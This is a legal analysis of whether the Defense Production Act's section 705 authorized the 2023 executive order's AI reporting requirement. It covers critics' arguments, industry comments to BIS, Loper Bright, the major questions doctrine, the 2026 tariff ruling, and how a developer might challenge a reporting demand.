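This is legally the weakest objection, because section 705 does not require a war, an emergency or a shortage. The Act as a whole is not confined to emergencies either. Mehra and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal paper that also sets out the critics' case, both quote its provision on making critical technology available for defense, which applies "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

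Past practice also suggests that the Act is not limited to emergencies. By Mehra's own account, President Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and President Reagan used it for research on fiber optics and microelectronics. BIS's industrial surveys do not depend on a crisis either, and limiting them to crises would defeat part of their purpose, which is to find weaknesses beforehand.

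A finding of scarcity matters for priority orders under Title I. Demanding the same finding before a study would be strange, because a study is one way to discover a shortage. High revenues don't prove that there is no shortage either. They show that customers are buying a lot of AI, but they are little evidence of whether any of it is dependable enough to guide a missile.

The complaint about an end date is partly right, because Section 4.2 had none. But the Act itself expires unless Congress renews it, and a later president can revoke an executive order. The next president revoked this one on his first day in office.

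The administration brought some of this criticism on itself by arguing, according to Politico, that the national security threat from AI warranted using the Act. When officials justify a demand by citing a danger, people will naturally ask whether the danger amounts to an emergency. The argument about industrial studies does not depend on there being an emergency, but BIS did not set it out at length until the September notice.

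Mehra makes a more careful version of the objection. She accepts that the Act covers "foreseeable emergencies" as well as active ones, but thinks the order addressed speculative harms and problems such as bias, fraud and job losses that have no direct connection to national security. She compares it to three earlier uses of the Act that she also considers unlawful: President Trump's 2020 order to keep meat-processing plants open, President Biden's planning for future pandemics, and his 2022 effort to speed up production of baby formula.

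Her point about bias and fraud is a fair criticism of the order as a whole, but less so of the reporting requirement. The order mentions fraud, discrimination and displaced workers in its opening statement of purpose, whereas section 4.2 applied to models that might help someone build weapons, attack computer systems or evade human control. Those dangers were still uncertain in 2023, but preparing for uncertain dangers is a large part of defense planning. If her view were applied strictly, the government could not study a supply chain until it was about to fail.

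### From a single survey to permanent reports

The order required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis", and Chilson argued that the Act "does not permit the President to micromanage industries" in that way. Having to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions is more like being a regulated bank than answering a survey, which has a defined subject and a closing date. Banking regulators have statutes that provide for continuing supervision.

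The duty also covered companies' plans. Chilson said a company had to report "if you are even thinking of getting over the threshold". He told the subcommittee that no existing model was thought to have met the threshold when the order came out. If that was right, the companies that received the first survey were mostly reporting on what they intended to build.

Burchett asked the witnesses whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. "Not that I am aware of," said Thierer. Chilson knew only of the recent request to AI companies. But the government has used section 705 for that purpose for years, and Chilson's written testimony for the same hearing mentions the industrial base assessments. BIS's Federal Register notice describes surveys the bureau conducts at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security,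 NASA and other agencies. Most ask about employment, finances, supply chains, production and research.

Later in the hearing, Chilson made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He said nobody had used the Act this way for "a regulatory purpose", to make a technology safer or more limited. The 2011 telecommunications survey comes close to a counterexample because it asked about security incidents, but it did not create a continuing duty.

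The text of section 705 favors the government on whether it can require repeated reports. It sets no limit on their number, and the duty to keep records is a continuing one, so Congress evidently did not have only one-time answers in mind. BIS also had a practical reason to ask repeatedly, because a January survey of such a fast-moving industry could be badly out of date by the end of the year.

Asking companies about their plans is not unusual either. BIS's standard surveys include questions about investment and competitive outlook. A serious study of an industry's capacity would count factories under construction as well as those already open, and a planned training run on a new computing cluster is a reasonable equivalent.

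BIS's proposal was more vulnerable because it was open-ended. Section 705 requires an official to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before the government uses the power. Requiring companies to notify BIS each quarter of planned large training runs could meet that condition, because the scope and purpose would be clear. But BIS also proposed to send detailed questions that could go beyond its four listed topics, one of which was already a catch-all. The scope of such an inquiry would be hard to define in advance. BIS could have narrowed the questions in a final rule or defined a new scope for each round.

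It is also unclear who in the defense establishment wanted the AI reports. BIS wrote that other agencies request its surveys, and that some surveys include "a few non-standard questions" to suit the agency concerned. For the AI reports, it cited the President's order and did not name a military office that had asked for them. A president can decide on his own that the military needs a study, but a Pentagon request listing the systems that would depend on the models would have made the link to national defense much easier to show.

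### What safety tests reveal about industry

Mace listed the test results that developers would have to hand over and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" Chilson said the requirement "surveils an entire industry segment for various potential risks unrelated to production". Mehra wrote that the order sought "abstract knowledge", while earlier uses of the Act had dealt with production capacity, supply chains and the allocation of resources. A test showing that a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus does not show how many models American companies can supply, or how soon.

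The best reply is that an industry's capabilities include the quality of what it makes. A government study of artillery shell makers that covered only how many shells they could produce in a month would be badly misleading if one shell in five failed to explode. BIS made much the same argument about AI. It wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them, so that it could judge which models the defense industry could use.

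That reply covers some of the required information much better than the rest. This is a rough ranking:

| Information | BIS's reason for wanting it | Connection to industrial capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs and large clusters | To learn how many companies can build such models | Strong |
| Reliability tests | To learn which models the defense industry can use | Fairly strong |
| Protection of models and training | To learn whether an enemy could disable or manipulate a model | Fairly strong if defense suppliers use the model |
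| Tests on finding and exploiting software flaws | To prepare for attacks by adversaries | Mixed, since the same skill is useful for defense |
| Tests on biological weapons and self-replication | To prepare for misuse by adversaries | Weak |
| Other information on safety or security risks | No single reason | Depends on the question |

BIS tried to connect the dangerous-capability tests to industry by arguing that if adversaries or terrorists could use AI to make weapons, the government might need to invest in the defense industry to counter them. A finding that new models make biological attacks easier, for example, might lead the government to pay for more vaccine production, which the Act allows. But such tests mainly measure a threat, whereas the industry-studies clause covers studies of what American industry can do for the national defense. BIS would have needed several more steps to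 get from a test result to a decision about production.

The survey questions might have settled whether the requirement went beyond the Act, but BIS treated the survey as confidential. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, gave some hints about the questions in its comments on the proposed rule. SIIA (2024) asked BIS not to focus on a "pause" in development or deployment, and to recognize that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is suitable for release. SIIA probably made these requests because BIS had asked about such things or seemed likely to. Such questions look more like a safety regulator's than a military buyer's, though a military buyer might also care how a supplier decides to release a model.

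SIIA also mentions that BIS collected benchmark scores for general performance, which fit much more obviously into a study of industrial capability. The survey seems to have mixed questions like these with others that fit less clearly, and a court could have upheld only some of them.

### Could a narrower order have stayed within the Act?

Even some critics think the Act can support demands on AI developers. Mehra sets three conditions for a lawful order: a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures that serve tangible defense needs. She thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, partly because of the President's own powers over foreign affairs. She would also allow the President to require developers to evaluate and train their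 models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks.

This is a large concession. Disclosure of security vulnerabilities would overlap with much of section 4.2. A duty to evaluate and train models would go further than President Biden's order, which did not require anyone to run a test. No provision of the Act obviously supports such a duty.

Mehra therefore objects largely to the explanation given in the order. The objection is serious because the legality of a demand under section 705 depends on its purpose. The government could lawfully ask about a model's errors to find out whether defense suppliers can trust it, but might have no power to ask the same question in an inquiry into biased hiring. Still, a better preamble would not have made it lawful to ask questions that had no real bearing on defense.

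*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* reaches a similarly qualified view. It describes the Act as a statute for securing the supply of critical materials and contrasts that with an order meant to prevent future AI crises. Yet it calls the Act "not a completely untenable source of authority for AI regulation". That is weak support, but it refers to regulation in general. A reporting requirement is easier to defend under section 705 than a rule about how a company must build its models, because that section is about reports.

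### What industry asked for in October 2024

In January 2024 Politico reported that technology lobbyists were trying to weaken the reporting requirement. When BIS took comments on its proposed rule that autumn, three large business associations and a technology policy center asked for changes, but none of them disputed BIS's authority.

The associations were SIIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The policy center, the Center for Data Innovation, gave its views in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*.

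| Organization | Disputed authority? | Preferred frequency | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | No | Every six or twelve months | 60 days for follow-up answers; a standard way to count computing power |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No | Every twelve months | Clearer instructions; secure and confidential handling |
| SIIA | No | Every six or twelve months | Less data; a safer channel than email |
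| Center for Data Innovation | No | No request | Thresholds based on performance; lighter duties for open-source projects |

All three associations said that BIS had underestimated the work of reporting. CCIA wrote that an average of 333 hours a year for each company "vastly underestimates" the time involved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had surveyed its members, said that a single report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customer demand and give legal advice.

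Industry groups also worried about security. BIS wanted companies to send their quarterly notifications by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if an intruder gets into the inbox and the password was sent there too. Mace had raised a similar concern in March, when she reminded the subcommittee that hackers had broken into Secretary Raimondo's email account the year before. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the reports to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be.

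Two of the comments are relevant to the question of authority, but neither raises it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said BIS had not justified quarterly reports, and SIIA asked the agency to collect only records "narrowly tailored to the 'national defense' concerns" in the proposal. But SIIA also accepted that BIS had a delegated role under the Act and said it supported the order's vision.

The Center for Data Innovation was even closer to BIS's position. It wrote that the data would help the government "understand U.S. industrial capabilities in AI", which is close to the wording of the industry-studies clause, though the center was not making a legal argument. But it objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk, and warned that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on a model's weights.

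NetChoice, another technology trade group, was more hostile to the administration's AI policy. In *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, its statement on a later Biden order about AI infrastructure, NetChoice says that Biden's previous orders "restricted AI development". This criticizes the policy, but an order can restrict development without exceeding the President's authority.

The associations did not address authority in their comments, but they may still have doubted that the rule was lawful. BIS had invited comments on every aspect of the proposal but said it was particularly interested in the schedule, the storage of data and the thresholds, and CCIA and SIIA organized their comments around that list. A trade group hoping to negotiate a longer deadline has little reason to begin by calling the program illegal. Comments also closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential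 election, and Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order if he won, so a company with doubts about the rule could wait for the result.

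## Would courts require clearer authorization from Congress?

Courts probably would not require clearer authorization for a simple survey of who is building the largest AI models, because section 705 expressly lets the President require reports. They would be more likely to require it for a permanent program of safety oversight. No court has applied the Supreme Court's recent rulings on presidential power to AI reports, so any forecast must rely on cases about steel mills, power plants, vaccines and tariffs.

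### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

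The DPA featured in the case because Title II then let the government take property for defense needs if it followed a set procedure. The government admitted that Truman had not used that procedure, which it considered too slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes, but decided against it.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has since become more influential than Black's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

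- If Congress has expressly or impliedly authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can give him.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he has only his own constitutional powers, though he and Congress may share some authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".
- If he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its weakest. A court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

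The AI reporting requirement falls into the first category if section 705 covers it. Otherwise, the President needs his own constitutional power to make private companies report, and it is hard to think of one. He commands the armed forces, but Jackson wrote that this does not make him commander of the nation's industry. Truman lost even though American troops were fighting and needed steel.

A challenger might argue that the requirement falls in the third category. Congress attached conditions to section 705, including a defined scope and a check for existing data, and a president who ignored them would be acting much as Truman did when he bypassed the DPA's own procedure. But that argument would work only if the president had ignored those conditions. In most cases, the result would depend on how a court read section 705.

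### What deference is left after Loper Bright

For 40 years, agencies had an advantage in disputes like this one because courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. That rule came from a 1984 case called *Chevron*, which the U.S. Supreme Court overruled on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing boats.

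In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court held that judges must use independent judgment to decide whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority. They may not defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous. The vote was 6–2, with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog.

BIS published its AI proposal less than three months later, so it could not have relied on *Chevron* to defend a final rule. A court would have decided for itself whether a review of AI safety tests counts as a study of what American industry can do for the national defense.

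*Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the APA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. That section still applies to regulations under the DPA. The President is not an agency under the APA, but he would be unlikely to get more deference than BIS. In the 2026 tariff case, the justices in the majority interpreted the statute without deferring to his reading.

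Section 705 still gives the government some room, because it covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to the administration of the Act. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a paper by an environmental law group, points out that Congress can still give agencies discretion by statute. Courts then enforce the limits of that discretion and check that the agency uses it reasonably. The *Loper Bright* majority gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility. Courts still owe significant deference to an agency's discretionary decisions and findings of fact, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024).

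In a case about AI reports, BIS could therefore expect a court to defer to it on how often companies must report, how much detail they must give, and whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold. It could also expect some deference on its prediction that military suppliers will need the most capable models. But the court would not defer on what "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act means, or on what counts as an industry study.

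It is less clear whether the words "in his discretion" apply to industry studies. They appear in the original sentence of section 705 but not in the sentence Congress added in 2003. The government would argue that the newer sentence describes what the President's existing authority "includes", so his discretion carries over. That seems the better reading, but it helps the government only after it has shown that it is conducting the kind of study the statute covers.

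### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political significance. A statute that could be read to grant the power is not enough.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set emission limits for power plants using the "best system of emission reduction". The agency claimed that this let it push electricity generation away from coal nationwide. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power.

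The Court required clarity because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and because Congress is unlikely to hand over a major decision in vague language. In a later case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett illustrated the second reason with the example of a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, she has arguably followed the instruction, but few parents would think they had agreed to the trip.

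In the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts listed several of the doctrine's main cases, all of which the government lost.

| Case | Words of the statute | Power claimed | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Stop evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
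| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Impose a vaccine mandate on workers | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move the country away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancel student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "Regulate" importation | Set tariffs of any size | Trillions of dollars |

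In each case, the statute used a general phrase that did not mention the power in dispute. Section 705 is different because it expressly mentions reports. It does not mention AI or safety tests, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the doctrine's strongest supporters, wrote in the tariff case that the doctrine "is not a magic words requirement". A reporting order therefore has clearer support in the statutory text than any of the measures in the table.

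The major questions doctrine matters only if BIS first persuades the court that section 705 covers the AI reports on an ordinary reading of the DPA's text and purpose, because otherwise the government loses anyway.

### What the Court decided about tariffs

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President regulate foreign-linked transactions in a declared emergency. The tariffs were at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and for a time the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

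On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The decision upheld a lower court ruling against both sets of tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The Court decided the question in a companion case to *Learning Resources* and ordered the *Learning Resources* suit dismissed because the companies had sued in the wrong court.

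The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, and only three of them relied on it.

| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the government fails it |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | The Court does not need it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and the government would pass it anyway |

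All six agreed on the ordinary reading of the statute. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do to foreign-linked transactions, such as "investigate", "block" and "regulate", and taxing is not one of them. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.

Justice Elena Kagan calculated that the statute's nine verbs, applied to 11 kinds of transaction, authorize 99 actions. A tariff was the "odd man out" because none of the other 98 raises revenue. An AI reporting requirement does well on this test, since section 705 lists reports.

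Kagan also looked at how Congress usually delegates power over tariffs. Congress had capped tariffs, limited how long they could last or required investigations first, and the President's reading of IEEPA would have let him avoid all those limits. A challenger could make a similar argument about safety reports. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency require reports from chemical makers, with special protection for small companies. If section 705 covered safety reports from any industry that might matter to defense, a president could use it to get around such limits. This is a good argument against an unlimited reading of section 705, but a weaker one against BIS's questions about capacity and reliability.

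Roberts's discussion of the doctrine, which only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett joined, relied heavily on the fact that tariffs are taxes. He wrote that the doctrine applied "with particular force" because the case involved Congress's control of public money. He also pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's half century, and that the stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases". A reporting requirement raises no money, so the first reason would not apply to it.

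The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that "emergency powers" tend to "kindle emergencies". He added that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA were still in effect, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. A president does not need an emergency to use section 705, and declaring one would probably not persuade these three justices.

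Another passage in the ruling could help a defender of AI reports. The government relied on *Algonquin*, a 1976 case that upheld import fees under a different trade statute. The majority distinguished that statute partly because it lets the President take such action "as he deems necessary", whereas IEEPA has no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Section 705 does have such language. All six justices in the majority joined this part of the opinion.

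### Is AI reporting a major question?

**Economic weight.** At an assumed $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined comes to $1 million. Even if BIS had underestimated the work by a factor of 100, the cost would be $100 million a year, compared with billions in *West Virginia*, the least specific of the dollar amounts Roberts cited.

An opponent would judge a reporting requirement by the importance of the AI industry, not the cost of the paperwork. Brian McGrail, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce in the Biden administration, has made a similar argument about President Trump's December 2025 order, which moved to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. McGrail called AI "a topic of rapidly increasing economic and political significance" and said that a new claim of authority over it should trigger the doctrine,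 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026).

His argument seems to cover the reporting program that his old department ran. But the importance of AI does not make every federal action on AI a major question. In the tariff case, Roberts looked at the significance of the authority the President had claimed. The power to require companies to answer questions may be fairly small, even when their industry is important.

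Courts could still treat the claimed power as a large one, because they look at what else the government could do if they accepted its argument. Gorsuch worried that, on the administration's reading of IEEPA, a later president could put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars to fight climate change. BIS's argument for AI reports would likewise justify permanent reporting by almost any industry that the military buys from. The companies' best argument about economic weight is therefore that the government could require reports from many other industries too.

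Judges are suspicious when officials find a large new power in an old statute. They are more comfortable with a power that the executive branch has used openly for years.

The government can point to a long practice of industrial surveys under section 705, but its closest precedent for the AI reports is the 2011 telecommunications survey, which no court has tested. In the tariff case the government also had a single precedent, President Richard Nixon's 10% tariff of 1971, imposed under an earlier statute with the same key words. Gorsuch dismissed it as "a single time, and one never tested in this Court".

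Long practice can even count against the government. Roberts noted that presidents had used IEEPA regularly for other purposes, which made it more telling that none had used it for tariffs. A challenger could make the same argument about decades of surveys on production, finances and suppliers. But the gap between asking a company about its factories and asking about its test results is much smaller than the gap between freezing foreign assets and taxing imports.

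**Fit with the statute and the agency.** In January 2022 the Supreme Court decided two vaccine mandate cases on the same day. In *NFIB v. OSHA* it blocked the mandate for workers at large employers because the workplace safety agency had authority over workplace hazards, not public health in general. In *Biden v. Missouri* it allowed a mandate for millions of health care workers. The statute in that case did not mention vaccines either, but the health department regularly set safety conditions for the facilities it funds.

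BIS would want courts to treat it like the health department. It runs industrial surveys, handles confidential business information and knows the defense supply chain, so questions about computing clusters and planned training runs are well within its experience. Questions about biological weapons and self-replication are harder to defend. Export control work has given BIS some expertise in dangerous technology, but it does not regulate the safety of domestic products. Those questions also have the weakest connection to the DPA's purpose, so the major questions doctrine would mostly reinforce an existing objection to them.

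In *West Virginia*, the Court gave weight to the fact that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact" a program like the agency's. Congress had not rejected AI reporting in this way when President Biden signed his order in October 2023. It had held hearings on AI, but it had only begun to consider the subject and had not voted down a reporting requirement.

At the March 2024 hearing, defenders of the order described it as a response to inaction by Congress. That weakened their position, because a challenger could quote them to argue that the order does what the major questions doctrine exists largely to prevent. The doctrine is meant to stop presidents from filling gaps that Congress has left, even when Congress is slow and the problem is urgent.

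Congress extended the DPA several times after the AI survey and never barred such reports. The government might argue that Congress has therefore accepted the practice, but this is weak evidence. In the tariff case, the government claimed that Congress, by reusing the same words in IEEPA, had adopted a 1975 court ruling that upheld Nixon's tariff. The majority replied that a single, limited decision of an intermediate court was not enough to give the words a settled meaning. There is no court decision on the AI reports, and the latest extension of the DPA changed only a date.

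The AI reporting requirement could not stop or delay a model, as a ban or a license requirement could. The powers at issue in the main cases were far more intrusive, since they would have closed power plants, stopped landlords from evicting tenants or canceled debts.

That is a strong practical argument, but it is not enough on its own. In the tariff case, the government argued that a president who may ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that a tax differs in kind from a ban, so it does not matter which is milder. A defender of AI reporting requirements should therefore rely on section 705's explicit mention of reports, and use the light burden as evidence that the requirements do not raise a major question.

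In 2024, states and businesses invoked the major questions doctrine against a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have made public companies disclose climate risks. The commission stopped defending the rule in March 2025, before the appeals court had ruled, so the case did not settle whether a disclosure requirement can be a major question. The climate rule also differed from the AI reporting requirement because it would have made thousands of companies publish information, while the AI reports were confidential and required from only a handful of companies.

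Together, the factors favor the government on the core of the requirement because the cost was small, the statute names the power, and BIS does this sort of work. They provide less support for quarterly safety reporting with open-ended questions, and would weigh against the government if it used the reports to control releases.

### Does national security change the test?

Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security. He did so in a concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a June 2025 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The Court upheld the charges 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. National security was not at issue in the case, so his remarks were an aside and are not binding.

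He reasoned that the doctrine is supposed to reflect what Congress normally intends. He wrote that Congress usually means to give the President broad authority and flexibility in "national security or foreign policy contexts", because it cannot predict the threats the President will face. The New Republic observed the following month that he had in effect argued against using the doctrine to limit the President's tariffs.

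He repeated the argument in his tariff dissent, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He wrote that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, says he had the stronger argument on this point.

By Kavanaugh's count, six of the nine justices would not apply the doctrine in a foreign affairs case. Three do not accept it, and he and the other two dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs. The remaining three used it in the tariff case. He called it at least an open question whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected an exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, but he left the question open for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

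An AI reporting order would be a difficult case for this exception. The DPA is a national security statute, and BIS wanted the reports partly to learn whether foreign adversaries could steal or misuse American models. But the order mainly required American companies to report on work they do in the United States.

The authorities Kavanaugh cited could support either side. He relied on a footnote in Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion that distinguishes "internal and external affairs" and allows Congress to delegate more freely over external affairs. American AI developers seem to fall under internal affairs, as American steel mills did. But he also relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court let the government detain an American citizen inside the United States under a general authorization to use military force. If he counts that as a national security case, a survey of defense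 technology might also qualify.

Gorsuch, by contrast, accepts that the doctrine may have less force when the President has constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces, that overlap with those of Congress. He does not think a statute's link to foreign affairs is enough. He asked whether climate change and a global pandemic would also count as foreign affairs, since the Court had applied the doctrine in cases about both. Under his approach, the government would have to tie the AI reports to the military's own needs. A demand for reliability data on models the Pentagon plans to use might qualify, but a general inquiry into AI risk would not.

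Gorsuch and Barrett also disagree about how clear Congress has to be. Gorsuch thinks broad or general words are not enough to grant an extraordinary power. Barrett thinks the doctrine is part of ordinary reading in context, and that "less obvious" clues can be enough. She would probably be easier to persuade than Gorsuch that a section about reports, with a sentence on industry studies, covers a new industry.

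A modest reporting order could thus plausibly win a majority. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson reject the demand for especially clear authorization, and in past domestic cases they have usually read broad grants of power generously. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might treat the DPA as a national security statute. The government would need only two of those three, or one of them and Barrett. But votes on tariffs and student debt are a poor guide to votes on AI, and any of these justices could decide that a particular question in the order has nothing to do with defense production.

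### Orders with a loose link to their statute

Lower courts have more experience than the Supreme Court with presidents who use a statute to pursue a goal somewhat different from the statute's own. Many of the cases involve the 1949 procurement act, which lets the President set policies for an economical and efficient system of government purchasing. President Clinton relied on the same act in *Reich*.

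In 1978 President Jimmy Carter was trying to control inflation, but Congress had not given him power to impose wage and price controls. He asked all companies to follow voluntary limits and required those seeking large government contracts to certify that they were complying. Labor unions sued, but in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the requirement because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and the statute's goals of economy and efficiency. If contractors held down wages and prices, the government would probably pay less over time.

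The court cautioned that it was not giving the President a "blank check", and stressed the likely savings to the government. It also relied on the fact that nobody has a right to a federal contract, so a company that disliked the limits could decline to bid.

President Biden used the same statute in September 2021, when he ordered federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would work more efficiently. Most courts that considered the order blocked it, at least for the states and companies that had sued.

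The appeals courts gave somewhat different reasons:

- The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and nearby states, read the statute as a power to make the government's own purchasing system more efficient. It did not think this extended to the health of contractors' employees.
- The Eleventh Circuit, in the Southeast, held that a general statement of purpose did not let the President impose such a sweeping condition on contractors, and looked for clearer authorization.
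- The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied the major questions doctrine. It worried that the government's argument had no limit, and that a president could use it to make contractors' employees lose weight.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. It found a close enough link between vaccination and efficient contracting, and held that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the President. President Biden ended the mandate the next month, and the court later threw out its decision because the dispute was over. The tariff ruling has since made an exemption for the President hard to defend. Three justices applied the doctrine directly to him, and the three dissenters objected because the case involved foreign affairs, not because they considered him exempt.

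A court applying *Kahn* would probably uphold most of the AI reporting requirement. BIS explained how information about AI developers would help it judge what the defense industry could rely on, a link at least as close as the one between wage limits and cheaper government purchasing. Section 705 is also a more specific grant of power than the general language Carter used. But unlike the companies in *Kahn*, an AI developer could not avoid the duty by turning down government work, so a court might want a stronger link than *Kahn* required.

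The contractor-mandate rulings would be a bigger problem for BIS. It began its legal argument with the DPA's policy statement that competitive industry supports the national defense. The Eleventh Circuit's approach would require BIS to find the power in section 705 itself, and to show that each group of questions served the administration of the Act or a real industry study. BIS could do that for its questions about capacity and reliability, but would find it much harder for the catch-all category.

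The Fifth Circuit's concern about limits is the same one Nancy Mace raised at the House hearing. If BIS had asked narrower questions and set an end date for the study, a court could have upheld the survey without deciding whether section 705 allows permanent reporting by every industry that sells to the military.

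## How would an AI developer challenge a reporting order in court?

Once an AI developer received a binding demand for information, it could sue the Commerce Department. It would ask a judge to suspend the demand, arguing that section 705 does not cover the questions. It could instead refuse to answer and wait for the government to take it to court, but it would risk penalties and face a legal test that favors the government. No developer appears to have tried either approach against the 2023 order. The closest example is a 2024 case in which cryptocurrency miners stopped a mandatory federal survey within days of suing.

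### Who can sue, and when

Suppose BIS has issued a final rule modeled on its 2024 proposal. Larkspur, an imaginary developer, is planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations, so it sends BIS a quarterly notification on 15 April. On 1 May BIS replies with detailed questions, some about tests of Larkspur's models for biological weapons risks. Larkspur has 30 days to answer.

To sue in federal court, Larkspur needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The cost of preparing the answers would be enough, and Larkspur could also cite the risk of prosecution and of losing control of its secrets.

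The order's loudest critics would have had more trouble suing because they did not have to file reports. They included the 20 state attorneys general who attacked it in February 2024 and the members of Congress who called it illegal. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual legislators generally cannot sue just because a law weakens Congress. A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, so a developer that did not want to confront BIS openly might leave the case to its association. But BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, so there were very few potential plaintiffs.

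The dispute must also be ripe, meaning developed enough for a court to decide. A suit against the executive order alone would probably have been premature, because the order only instructed Commerce to impose the duty. A suit against the proposed rule would also have been premature, because BIS could still have changed or dropped it. Once a rule is final, a company doesn't have to break it before suing. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug makers challenge a labeling rule before anyone had enforced it, because they had to either make expensive label changes or risk serious penalties. Larkspur would face a similar choice.

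The APA also requires "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. A published rule easily meets both conditions.

A survey letter sent without a new rule, like the one BIS issued in January 2024, is a harder case. The government could compare it to an ordinary administrative subpoena, which a recipient usually cannot challenge until the agency asks a judge to enforce it. But Commerce's regulations make its surveys compulsory, and section 705 punishes willful refusal even if no judge has ordered an answer. The letter therefore resembles the order in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), which required an Idaho couple to restore wetlands on their land and exposed them to growing penalties. The Supreme Court let the couple sue before the EPA went to court. A company could not sue this way over a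 request it may ignore, even if officials strongly encouraged it to answer.

### Why the suit would name Commerce and not the President

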